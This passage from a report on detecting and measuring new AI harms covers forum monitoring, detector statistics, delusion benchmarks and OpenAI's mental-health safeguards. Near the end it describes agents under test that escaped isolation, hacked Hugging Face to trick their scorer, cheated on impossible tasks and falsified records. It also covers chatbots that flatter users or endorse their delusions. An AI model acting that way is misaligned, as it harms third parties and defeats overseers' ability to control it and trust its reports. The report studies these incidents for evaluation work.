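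Forums can also reveal harms that experts have left off their lists. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, researchers from Google and the University of Edinburgh used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts and sort them into 47 types. They compared these types with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from expert sources. The Reddit types fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 categories, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. But they also included harms that the repository lacked, such as grief when a company withdraws or alters an AI companion. A jump in posts about this grief was visible within days when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model for good in February 2026.

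More than 70 percent of those posts concern harm to the person writing, so evaluators can learn little from forums about damage to institutions. Complaints also differ by product. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that users associated GPT more with safety and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy problems and Claude with security problems, so an evaluator who watches only one product's forum may miss another's problems. Some posts are also fake. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes marketing firms flooding the r/biohackers forum with promotional posts to influence chatbots' answers about health.

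Incident databases record specific events. The OECD's monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents drawn from news stories. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources, some of them about the deaths of two teenagers whose parents blame ChatGPT. Journalists readily cover deaths and lawsuits, but as Li and colleagues point out, a gradual harm may never produce a comparable event. If someone slowly becomes less willing to consider other people's views, a reporter has no single chatbot reply to quote as evidence.

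Developers' usage data cover far more people than any forum, including those who never post, but outsiders can seldom see the data. Even complete logs omit harm to third parties and the precautions that users take outside the product. The data also measure how often people do something, which can be a poor guide to how much it matters. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30.5 percent of complaints about GPT-5 on r/ChatGPT in the week after its launch involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI had reported that only a small share of messages concerned such topics.

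Clinicians may notice a change that the patient does not. PsyPost reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023, before there were any verified cases, that chatbots might feed delusions. He then received emails from users, relatives and journalists about very long conversations that had turned unusual ideas into firm false beliefs. Monthly views of his article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage increased. Publicity can bring in more reports even if the number of cases hasn't changed. Clinicians also see only people who seek help, so they can't tell what share of users fall ill. Helplines may hear from people earlier, but they will spot a pattern only if staff ask about chatbots and record the answers.

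Experts can probe a model without a fixed list of questions. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and recommends red-teaming and continuous monitoring after release. Casper and Mindermann list fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release as one priority for protecting users' mental health. Such screening can find strange behaviour before it affects anyone, but an expert who talks to a model for an afternoon won't experience what a lonely user does over six months. Developers must also act on what experts find. OpenAI failed to act on its testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update.

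Structured foresight can begin before a product exists. In scenario analysis, evaluators write out the steps by which a product could cause harm and the first signs they would expect to see. Li and colleagues sketch a scenario in which someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and acceptable, but the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps offering them. An early sign might be that the person asks the same question in session after session. In expert elicitation, specialists separately estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is, then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. Neither method shows that a harm has occurred. Østergaard's warning came two years before the editorial on emerging cases, but people remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones.

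### How the r/ChatGPT study worked

Dai and colleagues took raw forum posts and turned them into a measured trend. They excluded deleted posts and any with fewer than ten words or two comments. The remaining posts came from 89,346 people. About half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before, so a few enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the trends. The analysis had five steps:

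1. Convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to describe each embedding with a few features from a limited set. This one had 128 features and used up to four per post.
3. Have a language model name each feature, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers then dropped features that were generic, rare or about images and product releases, which left 86.
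4. Have a language model label every post for each remaining feature, taking the majority of three answers.
5. Calculate each feature's share of daily posts, smooth it over 30 days, and fit a line that can bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases.

Posts about therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. These trends were largely separate. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 had both labels. Therapy posts were more likely than average to mention privacy, while companionship posts more often included complaints that the model had recently got worse.

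Both lines bent upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. That date is approximate, because the nearest other dates on which a line could bend were 10 January and 30 July. OpenAI had also introduced memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, which might have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

### The six-month lead

Dai and colleagues replayed the posts in date order through a monitoring program to find out when someone watching at the time could have noticed. The program learned a new set of topics whenever the old set no longer described incoming posts well, which happened three times. It also tested whether chosen topics had become more common.

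The test works like a series of bets against the claim that a topic has grown by no more than 5 percent. The program starts with a wealth, *W*, of 1, and each day it calculates

new *W* = old *W* × (1 + λ(*x* − *m*))

Here *x* is the topic's share of that day's posts, *m* is 1.05 times its earlier average, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the program adjusts over time. The program raises an alert when *W* passes 10. If the topic's share has not grown by more than 5 percent, the chance that this ever happens is at most 10 percent. If the program watches 64 topics, it raises an alert for a topic only when that topic's *W* passes 640, which keeps the overall chance of a false alert to at most 10 percent.

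The program raised the alert on 20 October 2024 when it monitored only the therapy topic, and on 17 December when it allowed for 64 topics. Those dates were about six months and just over four months before the public controversy over GPT-4o's flattery, which began in the last week of April 2025.

This lead is measured against the row about flattery, though, not against all press coverage. Dai and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article on AI therapy from 25 October 2024, five days after the earliest alert, and a Bloomberg article from that December. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance on GPT-4o in a safety document in August 2024. But most of the coverage consisted of personal stories, so an alert about five months after GPT-4o's release would still have added evidence that this use was growing.

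The lead also depended on hindsight. The researchers already knew that therapy mattered when they chose which topics to test. The set of topics learned in March 2023 included therapy but produced no alert for it, probably because the program had learned the topic too crudely. In the set learned in September 2023, the closest topic was medical and psychological advice. With an allowance for 64 topics, its alert came in the second half of May 2025, after the controversy. Only the set learned in April 2024 gave the long lead.

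### How many false alarms to expect

The 10 percent limit covers only statistical false alarms, in which a topic seems to grow but hasn't. Most wasted effort will come from topics that really grow but turn out to be harmless. For example, posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT triggered an alert on 25 October 2024, five days after the therapy alert. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone at the time would have thought gratitude important to society.

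They give alert dates for only five topics, but their three-year trends allow a rough estimate for the rest. Of about 80 topics with published trends, 16 grew clearly after correction for multiple testing. Four of these concern emotional engagement: therapy, attachment, romance and giving ChatGPT a name. Several others, such as privacy worries, data leaks between chats and medical questions, might deserve a closer look. About six are routine complaints or signs of regular use, including slow replies, error messages and lost conversations. A team monitoring every topic should therefore expect roughly three other alerts for each one about emotional engagement.

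The test can also miss growth in rare topics for months or years. If a topic doubles from 1 to 2 percent of posts, *W* grows by less than 1 percent a day even at the largest stake, and takes about eight months to reach 10. If a topic doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the alert takes more than six years. A deadly harm could easily be that rare on a forum. The cap on λ causes much of this delay, so a team looking for rare topics should raise it. People should also read the rare posts.

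Software that selects posts makes further errors. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, researchers checked 50 posts that the software had flagged as describing AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. About 30 percent of the flagged posts did not describe AI harm, which implies more than 170,000 mistaken posts among the 575,000 it flagged. The software found 97 percent of the genuine posts in this sample, but that figure is probably too high for the full collection, where it rejected about nine posts in ten. If it wrongly rejected one in 50 of those, as in the sample, it found only about 80 percent of the genuine posts and missed about 100,000. That estimate is also uncertain because it rests on a single missed post. The researchers deliberately accepted false positives to avoid missing new harms, and 45 percent of the posts they kept expressed user frustration, much of it about routine problems.

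### Standing channels for alerts

A one-off study can find signs of a risk, but someone with the power to act has to receive them. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal criteria for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it isn't required to do either.

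A mental-health signal could qualify because the Act's definition of systemic risk, as summarised by Vanschoren, includes foreseeable negative effects on public health. A rise in Reddit posts alone would probably be too vague. The panel would have a stronger case if it also had transcripts, clinicians' reports and a plausible account of how the model contributes to the harm.

The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This requirement suits sudden failures better than gradual harm, because a developer has no incident to report when a million people each become slightly more dependent on its chatbot. Even after a death, a developer may dispute that its model played any part.

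Continuous monitoring can start without an incident. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) proposes asking chatbots questions on a wide range of political topics every day or week and keeping the answers. It cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Chatbots' answers vary between people and from week to week, so a one-off audit quickly becomes outdated, and researchers usually can't recover what a chatbot told voters last month. A continuous record would reveal changes that developers had not announced and let researchers compare companies.

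Someone has to choose the questions, so this kind of monitoring is better at detecting changes in a known problem than at finding an unknown one. It records what chatbots say but not what readers do with it, and test accounts may not receive the same answers as long-standing users. The archive may be the most valuable part for emerging risks, because if a new harm comes to light in 2028, researchers could search two years of saved answers to see when the behaviour began. Metaxa and Engler concede that covering many topics, models, countries and languages would be costly and complex.

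### What developers promise to look for

Developers are best placed to notice new harms in their own products, but few promise to look for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and don't define a process for detecting new threats.

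The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The frameworks focus on catastrophes, and a company might handle problems such as emotional dependence under other policies. Written commitments still matter because the law increasingly refers to them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but failing to search for unknown risks would hardly violate a framework that never promised a search.

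According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication to their frameworks in 2025, and a minority of frameworks cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. These additions are useful, but others had already named these risks, and adding them is different from searching for risks that no one has named. In August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* still described the frameworks' real-world effectiveness as largely untested.

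A commissioner or regulator could ask each developer who checks user complaints for unfamiliar harms, how often they do so, and who can order an investigation. Casper and Mindermann likewise call for clear internal processes for escalating concerns and reporting incidents.

### Which signals to pursue

No team can investigate every alert. One workable approach is to score each signal from 0 to 2 on four criteria.

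| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Annoyance | Lasting distress, or loss of money, work or privacy | Death, serious illness or injury, or abuse |
| Mechanism | Nobody can explain how the AI would cause it | A plausible explanation | An explanation backed by transcripts or experiments |
| People exposed | Fewer than 10,000 | Up to a million, or unknown | More than a million, or mainly children or other vulnerable people |
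| Reversibility | Ends when the developer fixes the product | Recovery takes months | Permanent, or nobody can recall the product |

The team then applies these rules in order:

1. If severity is 0, pass the signal to the developer's product team and close it.
2. If severity is 2 and the mechanism scores at least 1, investigate at once, even on a single credible report.
3. Otherwise, add up the four scores. Investigate at 5 or more. Below that, keep watching and score the signal again when new evidence arrives.

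The therapy signal of October 2024 would have passed under the second rule, because a bad answer to someone in crisis could plausibly lead to a death. The gratitude signal would have been closed under the first rule. Data leaks between chats would score 1 for severity, 1 for mechanism, 2 for exposure and 2 for reversibility, since nobody can take back leaked information. The total of 6 would justify an investigation.

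Posts claiming that ChatGPT was conscious are a harder case. They could have triggered an alert as early as 30 December 2024. A reasonable score then might have been 1 on every criterion, or 4 in total, so the team would have kept watching. In May 2025, *Rolling Stone* published what Dai and colleagues believe was the first report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT. That report would have raised the severity score to 2 and started an investigation.

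The table leaves out the number of posts because it depends on what people find worth posting. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and a small team could require a total of 6 under the third rule. It should keep the second rule as it is, since missing a deadly harm is far worse than wasting a week. Teams should also record why they closed each signal and have someone else re-examine a random tenth of the closed ones every few months. If several turn out to have been real harms, the cut-offs are too strict.

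## Measuring a new risk and deciding what to do

Once a team has decided to investigate a signal, it needs to find out exactly what the harm is, how many people it affects and whether the AI system contributes to it. This usually takes six steps:

1. Define the harm precisely enough that two people who read the same conversation agree on whether it is there.
2. Reproduce the behaviour, so that others can test it under known conditions.
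3. Estimate how many people it affects.
4. Estimate how serious it is for them.
5. Test whether the system causes it.
6. Decide whether to add it to standard testing.

Teams can work on several steps at once and often have to act before they finish. Chatbots that reinforce delusions or emotional dependence are the best example so far, because researchers and OpenAI have attempted most of the steps and published the results.

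### Agreeing on what counts

The first reports came from journalists, families and clinicians, often under the name "AI psychosis". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two early clinical papers, a case study of one person and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such reports show that there is something to measure, but they don't establish what should be counted. Psychosis is a clinical condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought. A delusion is one symptom, a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Moore and colleagues chose the term "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

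Researchers analysed chat logs donated by 19 people, or their families, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the donors came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. After reading samples, the researchers wrote 53 codes, or labels for types of message, and reduced them to 28 over several rounds of labelling and discussion. One code is for messages in which the chatbot claims or implies that it is conscious, and another is for messages in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts. Each code has a written description, with examples that fit and examples that don't.

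The researchers had a language model label all the messages, then checked 560 of the labels themselves. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. That figure flatters the model, because two raters who guess at random will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement was about 49 percent, so κ = (0.779 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57. The researchers scored 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure for groups of raters, so the model agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with one another.

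A model can perform acceptably on average across codes but poorly on one of them. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so more than a third of the flags for violence were wrong. Because they read only flagged messages, they could not find those that the model had missed, such as messages that use a euphemism for suicide.

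Clinicians also disagree about whether a reply is desirable. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. If about half of the replies were undesirable, that is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. A team whose raters agree no better than this should narrow its definition, or publish one estimate under a strict reading and another under a lenient one.

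### Reproducing the behaviour

A chat log records what one model did on one occasion. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turned the donated logs into a test that others can run on new models. The test uses 589 conversation excerpts, each up to 20 messages long. The model under test reads the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model checks that reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The test then discards the reply and moves on to the user's next real message.

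Every model therefore faces the same conversations, which makes the comparison fair. But the user never reacts to the new reply, so a model that would have calmed someone down early on gets no credit for it.

In the original conversations, 86.2 percent of the chatbot replies tested for delusional behaviour showed it. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, showed it in 15.6 percent of its replies. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers reran it on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3 percent. The fair comparison is therefore between 50.3 and 15.6 percent, and the drop is still large. Anyone who builds a test from known failures should rerun the old model in this way, because otherwise almost any new model will seem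 to be an improvement.

Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Long conversations also made models less safe. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Tests with only short conversations will tend to miss this effect.

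### Estimating how common it is

Donated logs can't show how common a harm is. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, but the researchers had recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions. Estimating the rate among all users requires a random sample of them or a search of everyone's conversations.

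With a rare harm, a random sample can easily contain no cases. Suppose researchers study 1,000 users and find none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

When a study finds no cases of harm, dividing 3 by the number of people studied gives roughly the highest rate of harm that the study cannot rule out. For a study of 1,000 users, that rate is 0.3 percent, which would be 3 million people for a product with a billion users. To rule out a rate above 0.07 percent, researchers would need to study about 4,300 users without finding a single case. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, they would need 300,000.

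A developer can avoid this problem by searching all its traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show certain signs of mental distress in a given week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, and the totals below are based on that figure.

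| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures count signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they include people who would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. They also cover a single week, so the number who show such signs at some point in a year is probably higher.

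OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It has since published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The first gives the number of weekly users as more than 900 million, but neither includes new prevalence figures, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the share of affected users has risen or fallen since October 2025.

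### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

To find rare cases in hundreds of millions of conversations, a developer needs automatic detection. Suppose that 0.07 percent of users are affected and that a detector has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 percent of affected users, and 99 percent specificity, meaning it correctly passes over 99 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 users:

- 70 are affected, and the detector flags 63 of them
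- 99,930 are not affected, and the detector flags about 999 of them

Only 63 of the 1,062 flags are correct, or about 6 percent. The detector is accurate by ordinary standards, but there are so many unaffected users that a 1 percent error rate among them produces the other 999 flags. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical example and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

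Anyone who simply counted the flags would put the rate at 1.06 percent, about 15 times too high. If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can correct the count:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the correction gives (0.01062 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.07 percent. But it is extremely sensitive to small errors. If the specificity were 98.94 percent instead of 99, the same number of flags could appear with no affected users. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include its detector's error rates, which makes its 0.07 percent hard to check.

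A second check removes most false positives. If reviewers as accurate as the detector examine the 1,062 flagged users, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, they will confirm about 57 real cases and wrongly confirm about 10, so 85 percent of confirmed cases will be right. Researchers should also review a random sample of the users the detector did not flag, the only way to estimate how many cases it misses.

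### Estimating severity

A prevalence figure counts a strange message and a hospital admission equally. In the donated logs, some people developed pseudoscientific theories, one tried to found a church, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. An average severity score would obscure the death, so it is better to report how many people suffered each outcome, how long it lasted and whether they recovered.

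In the logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases after users expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases. It is unclear how often they encouraged violence, because Moore and colleagues give the figure as a third in one place and 17 percent in another.

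But a log only records what happens in the app. To find out about a lost job, a divorce or a psychiatric admission, researchers have to ask the person or their family, or consult medical records. For some of these donors, interviews and journalists' investigations corroborated the evidence in the logs.

### Testing whether the system causes the harm

Patterns in the logs may look like cause and effect without being so. For example, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, even allowing for how far into the conversation the message came. But someone falling in love with a chatbot would probably keep talking whatever it said. The logs also lack a comparison group. Chatbots may flatter heavy users who never become delusional just as much, and Moore and colleagues say their codes are not unique to delusional conversations. An affordable next step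 would be to apply the same codes to logs from people who used chatbots equally heavily and stayed well.

*DelusionEval* shows that different models reply very differently to the same message, so the reply a user gets depends on the developer's choices. It does not show that a better reply changes what the user believes afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues argue for treating the model as an intervention, much like a drug, and measuring its effects on people with tools from the behavioural sciences.

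Researchers can't ethically assign people who are prone to psychosis to a chatbot that endorses delusions. But a developer can give a new safeguard to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. If signs of delusion then become less common in that half than in the other, the chatbot's earlier replies were probably contributing to them.

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.07 to 0.06 percent, such a test would need about a million users in each group, even if the detector made no errors. With the detector described above, false alarms would raise that number to about 21 million. No university could recruit that many people, but the developer of a product with 900 million weekly users could run the test during an ordinary staged release. An independent monitor should be able to end the delay early if the safeguard clearly works.

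In the process OpenAI describes, the company defines and measures a problem, has outside experts review it, changes the model, and measures again. The process has no step for establishing that ChatGPT causes the harm, and OpenAI did not wait for such evidence before acting. This order is sensible for changes that take little effort and are easy to undo.

### Adding the risk to standard tests

A new test is ready for routine use when raters agree on what counts as a failure, the test separates better models from worse ones, and the developer could act on a bad result. For a severe harm, these conditions are enough even if the cause is still in doubt.

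In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for its future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the version released on 3 October. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on the emotional reliance test, and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on the test for delusions, psychosis and mania.

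OpenAI built both tests around cases in which its existing models did badly, so the low starting scores don't represent ordinary conversations. Its other measurements show smaller improvements.

| Topic | Fewer failures on the automated test | Fewer failures in ordinary traffic | Fewer undesired replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | About 90 percent | 65 percent | 39 percent |
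| Emotional reliance | About 95 percent | About 80 percent | 42 percent |
| Suicide and self-harm | About 60 percent | 65 percent | 52 percent |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5, so their column is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, results improved more on the automated tests than in ordinary traffic on exactly the two topics for which OpenAI had just written new tests. When a developer has both designed a test and used it to guide improvements, a commissioner should also ask for results from ordinary traffic or independent raters.

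OpenAI's later tests cover risks that build up gradually. By February 2026 it was simulating extended conversations about mental health, and in May it reported that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The May work does not cover delusions, and its figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20 to 30 percent and a rise from 60 to 90 percent are both improvements of 50 percent.

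### Tests with simulated users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* applies this kind of testing to a much wider range of concerns, using 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of the metrics, 460 test whether a model does something helpful, such as encouraging the user's relationships with other people, and 349 test whether it avoids something harmful, such as undermining those relationships.

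For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model then played the user in a conversation of up to six turns and tried at set points to make the chatbot fail. A third model judged the result. Testing ten chatbots on 809 metrics, with six conversations per metric, produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 percent. On the metrics for emotional dependence, they avoided the harmful behaviours only 35.0 percent of the time.

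The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This is respectable, but several experts reviewed the same conversations for only four of the 809 metrics, with nine conversations per metric. The figure therefore appears to rest on 36 conversations, which gives it a margin of error from about 68 to 92 percent. The experts also disagreed with one another, especially about whether a model was helping someone learn. On one benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test of avoiding harm. ImpactBench proposes auditing that result before blaming the models, which is wise because a test that every model fails may be faulty.

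These scores can't be read as effects on people, for several reasons:

- No person takes part, so nobody becomes lonelier, more dependent or less skilled.
- The simulated user tries to provoke failures. A failure rate of 65 percent under pressure says nothing about how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.
- Six turns are too few for dependence or a change of belief to develop.
- The models ran without the memory, safeguards and other features of the finished products.
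- A behaviour that experts consider harmful may turn out to have little effect, or an effect on something else.

The British trial of warm and cold models illustrates the last of these. Warmth increased attachment but did not detectably change emotional health, so a benchmark that penalised warmth would have given a useful warning about attachment and a misleading one about emotional health. Only the trial could show which warning was misleading. Tests with simulated users are most useful for comparing versions of a model quickly.

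### Investigating a single incident

Some new risks first appear as one large event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In such a case, investigators can't yet estimate how often these events occur, and they have to reconstruct what happened and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dates from 7 July onwards. The investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files the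 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but expected it to help the group. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

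METR is unusually frank about the limits of this work:

- **Scope.** The team did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach went. A later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.
- **Missing and altered records.** The transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main channel. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, all of them apparently small experiments.
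- **Analysis by AI.** The team could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it misled them.
- **Dependence on the company.** METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, it knows of no redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

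The investigation has the same weakness as the donated chat logs, because the researchers saw only cases selected for the behaviour they were studying. Of the agents already using the shared channel before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came only from those that had used the channel or shown signs of the intrusion. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would start looking for a way to cheat.

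The team also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had shut it down, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the behaviour. The findings on motive suggest a standard test. Evaluators could give agents both possible and impossible tasks in a securely isolated environment, and count how often the agents report that a task can't be done, how often they cheat, and how often they recruit others.

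### The evidence dilemma

The delusion case illustrates the evidence dilemma. Monitoring of public forums could have raised an alert in October 2024. OpenAI published prevalence figures a year later, and *DelusionEval* appeared in August 2026. Nobody has yet established how far chatbots cause delusions. Waiting for proof would have left users without new protection for about two years, but developers who acted on the first alert would have been responding to a rise in forum posts about therapy, which might have been harmless.

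No procedure removes the dilemma, but a decision-maker can make mistakes in either direction less costly. A simple rule is to introduce a safeguard when

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the harm is real and the system contributes to it, *B* is the harm that the safeguard would then prevent before the next review, and *C* is what the safeguard costs over the same period. If *B* is 20 times *C*, the safeguard is worth having as soon as *p* exceeds 5 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but writing down rough values exposes what people actually disagree about. One person may doubt that the harm exists, while another thinks the remedy is too expensive.

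The rule also requires much stronger evidence for a safeguard that the developer can't withdraw at the next review, because *C* then includes every later year in which the safeguard may turn out to have been a mistake. If the developer can withdraw it, *C* covers only a few months of inconvenience.

OpenAI's measures in October 2025 were mostly reversible. They included reminders to take breaks during long sessions, easier access to crisis helplines and the transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models. A later safeguard used short notes to carry safety warnings from one conversation to the next. OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary replies worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. But a reversible step may still hurt people before it is reversed, as the grief over the withdrawal of GPT-4o showed.

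Detector errors limit what a developer should do automatically. With 800 million weekly users, the detector in the example above would correctly flag about 500,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million. Showing all of them a helpline number would do little harm, but it would be indefensible to suspend their accounts or contact their families without a human check first.

A commissioner or developer can agree in advance on what action each stage of evidence should trigger. The review periods below are suggestions for a serious but gradual harm. A sudden harm would need shorter periods.

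| Evidence so far | Reasonable action | Review after |
|---|---|---|
| Credible reports, but no agreed definition | Preserve the records, appoint someone to investigate and offer affected users help | One month |
| Raters agree on the definition and testers can reproduce the behaviour | Introduce reversible safeguards and draft a standard test | Three months |
| Estimates of how common and how severe the harm is | Set a pass mark for new releases and strengthen protection for the people most at risk | Six months |
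| A controlled comparison of the system's effect on people | Make the safeguards permanent, change them or remove them | One year |

Each review needs a named decision-maker and a written statement of which results would lead them to tighten, keep or lift the safeguard. It also needs a default in case the evidence has not arrived by then. A minor restriction can lapse, but a safeguard against deaths should stay in place, because otherwise a developer could get rid of it by not funding the study.

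## Getting access to models, records and users

An evaluator may need three things that a developer controls: the model, records of how people use it, and users whose experience researchers can observe or vary at random. Few study designs need all three, but developers often grant one without the others. For example, a team with deep access to a model may learn nothing about its users. Researchers who have collected survey answers for a year may not know which model their participants were talking to.

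| Design | Model | Records of use | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A pinned version | Participants' logs, to check exposure | Volunteers, assigned at random |
| Randomised encouragement | Dates of version changes | Logs or donated chats | Volunteers, half of whom receive a nudge |
| Panel without randomisation | Dates of version changes | Logs or donated chats, if participants agree | Volunteers who answer repeated surveys |
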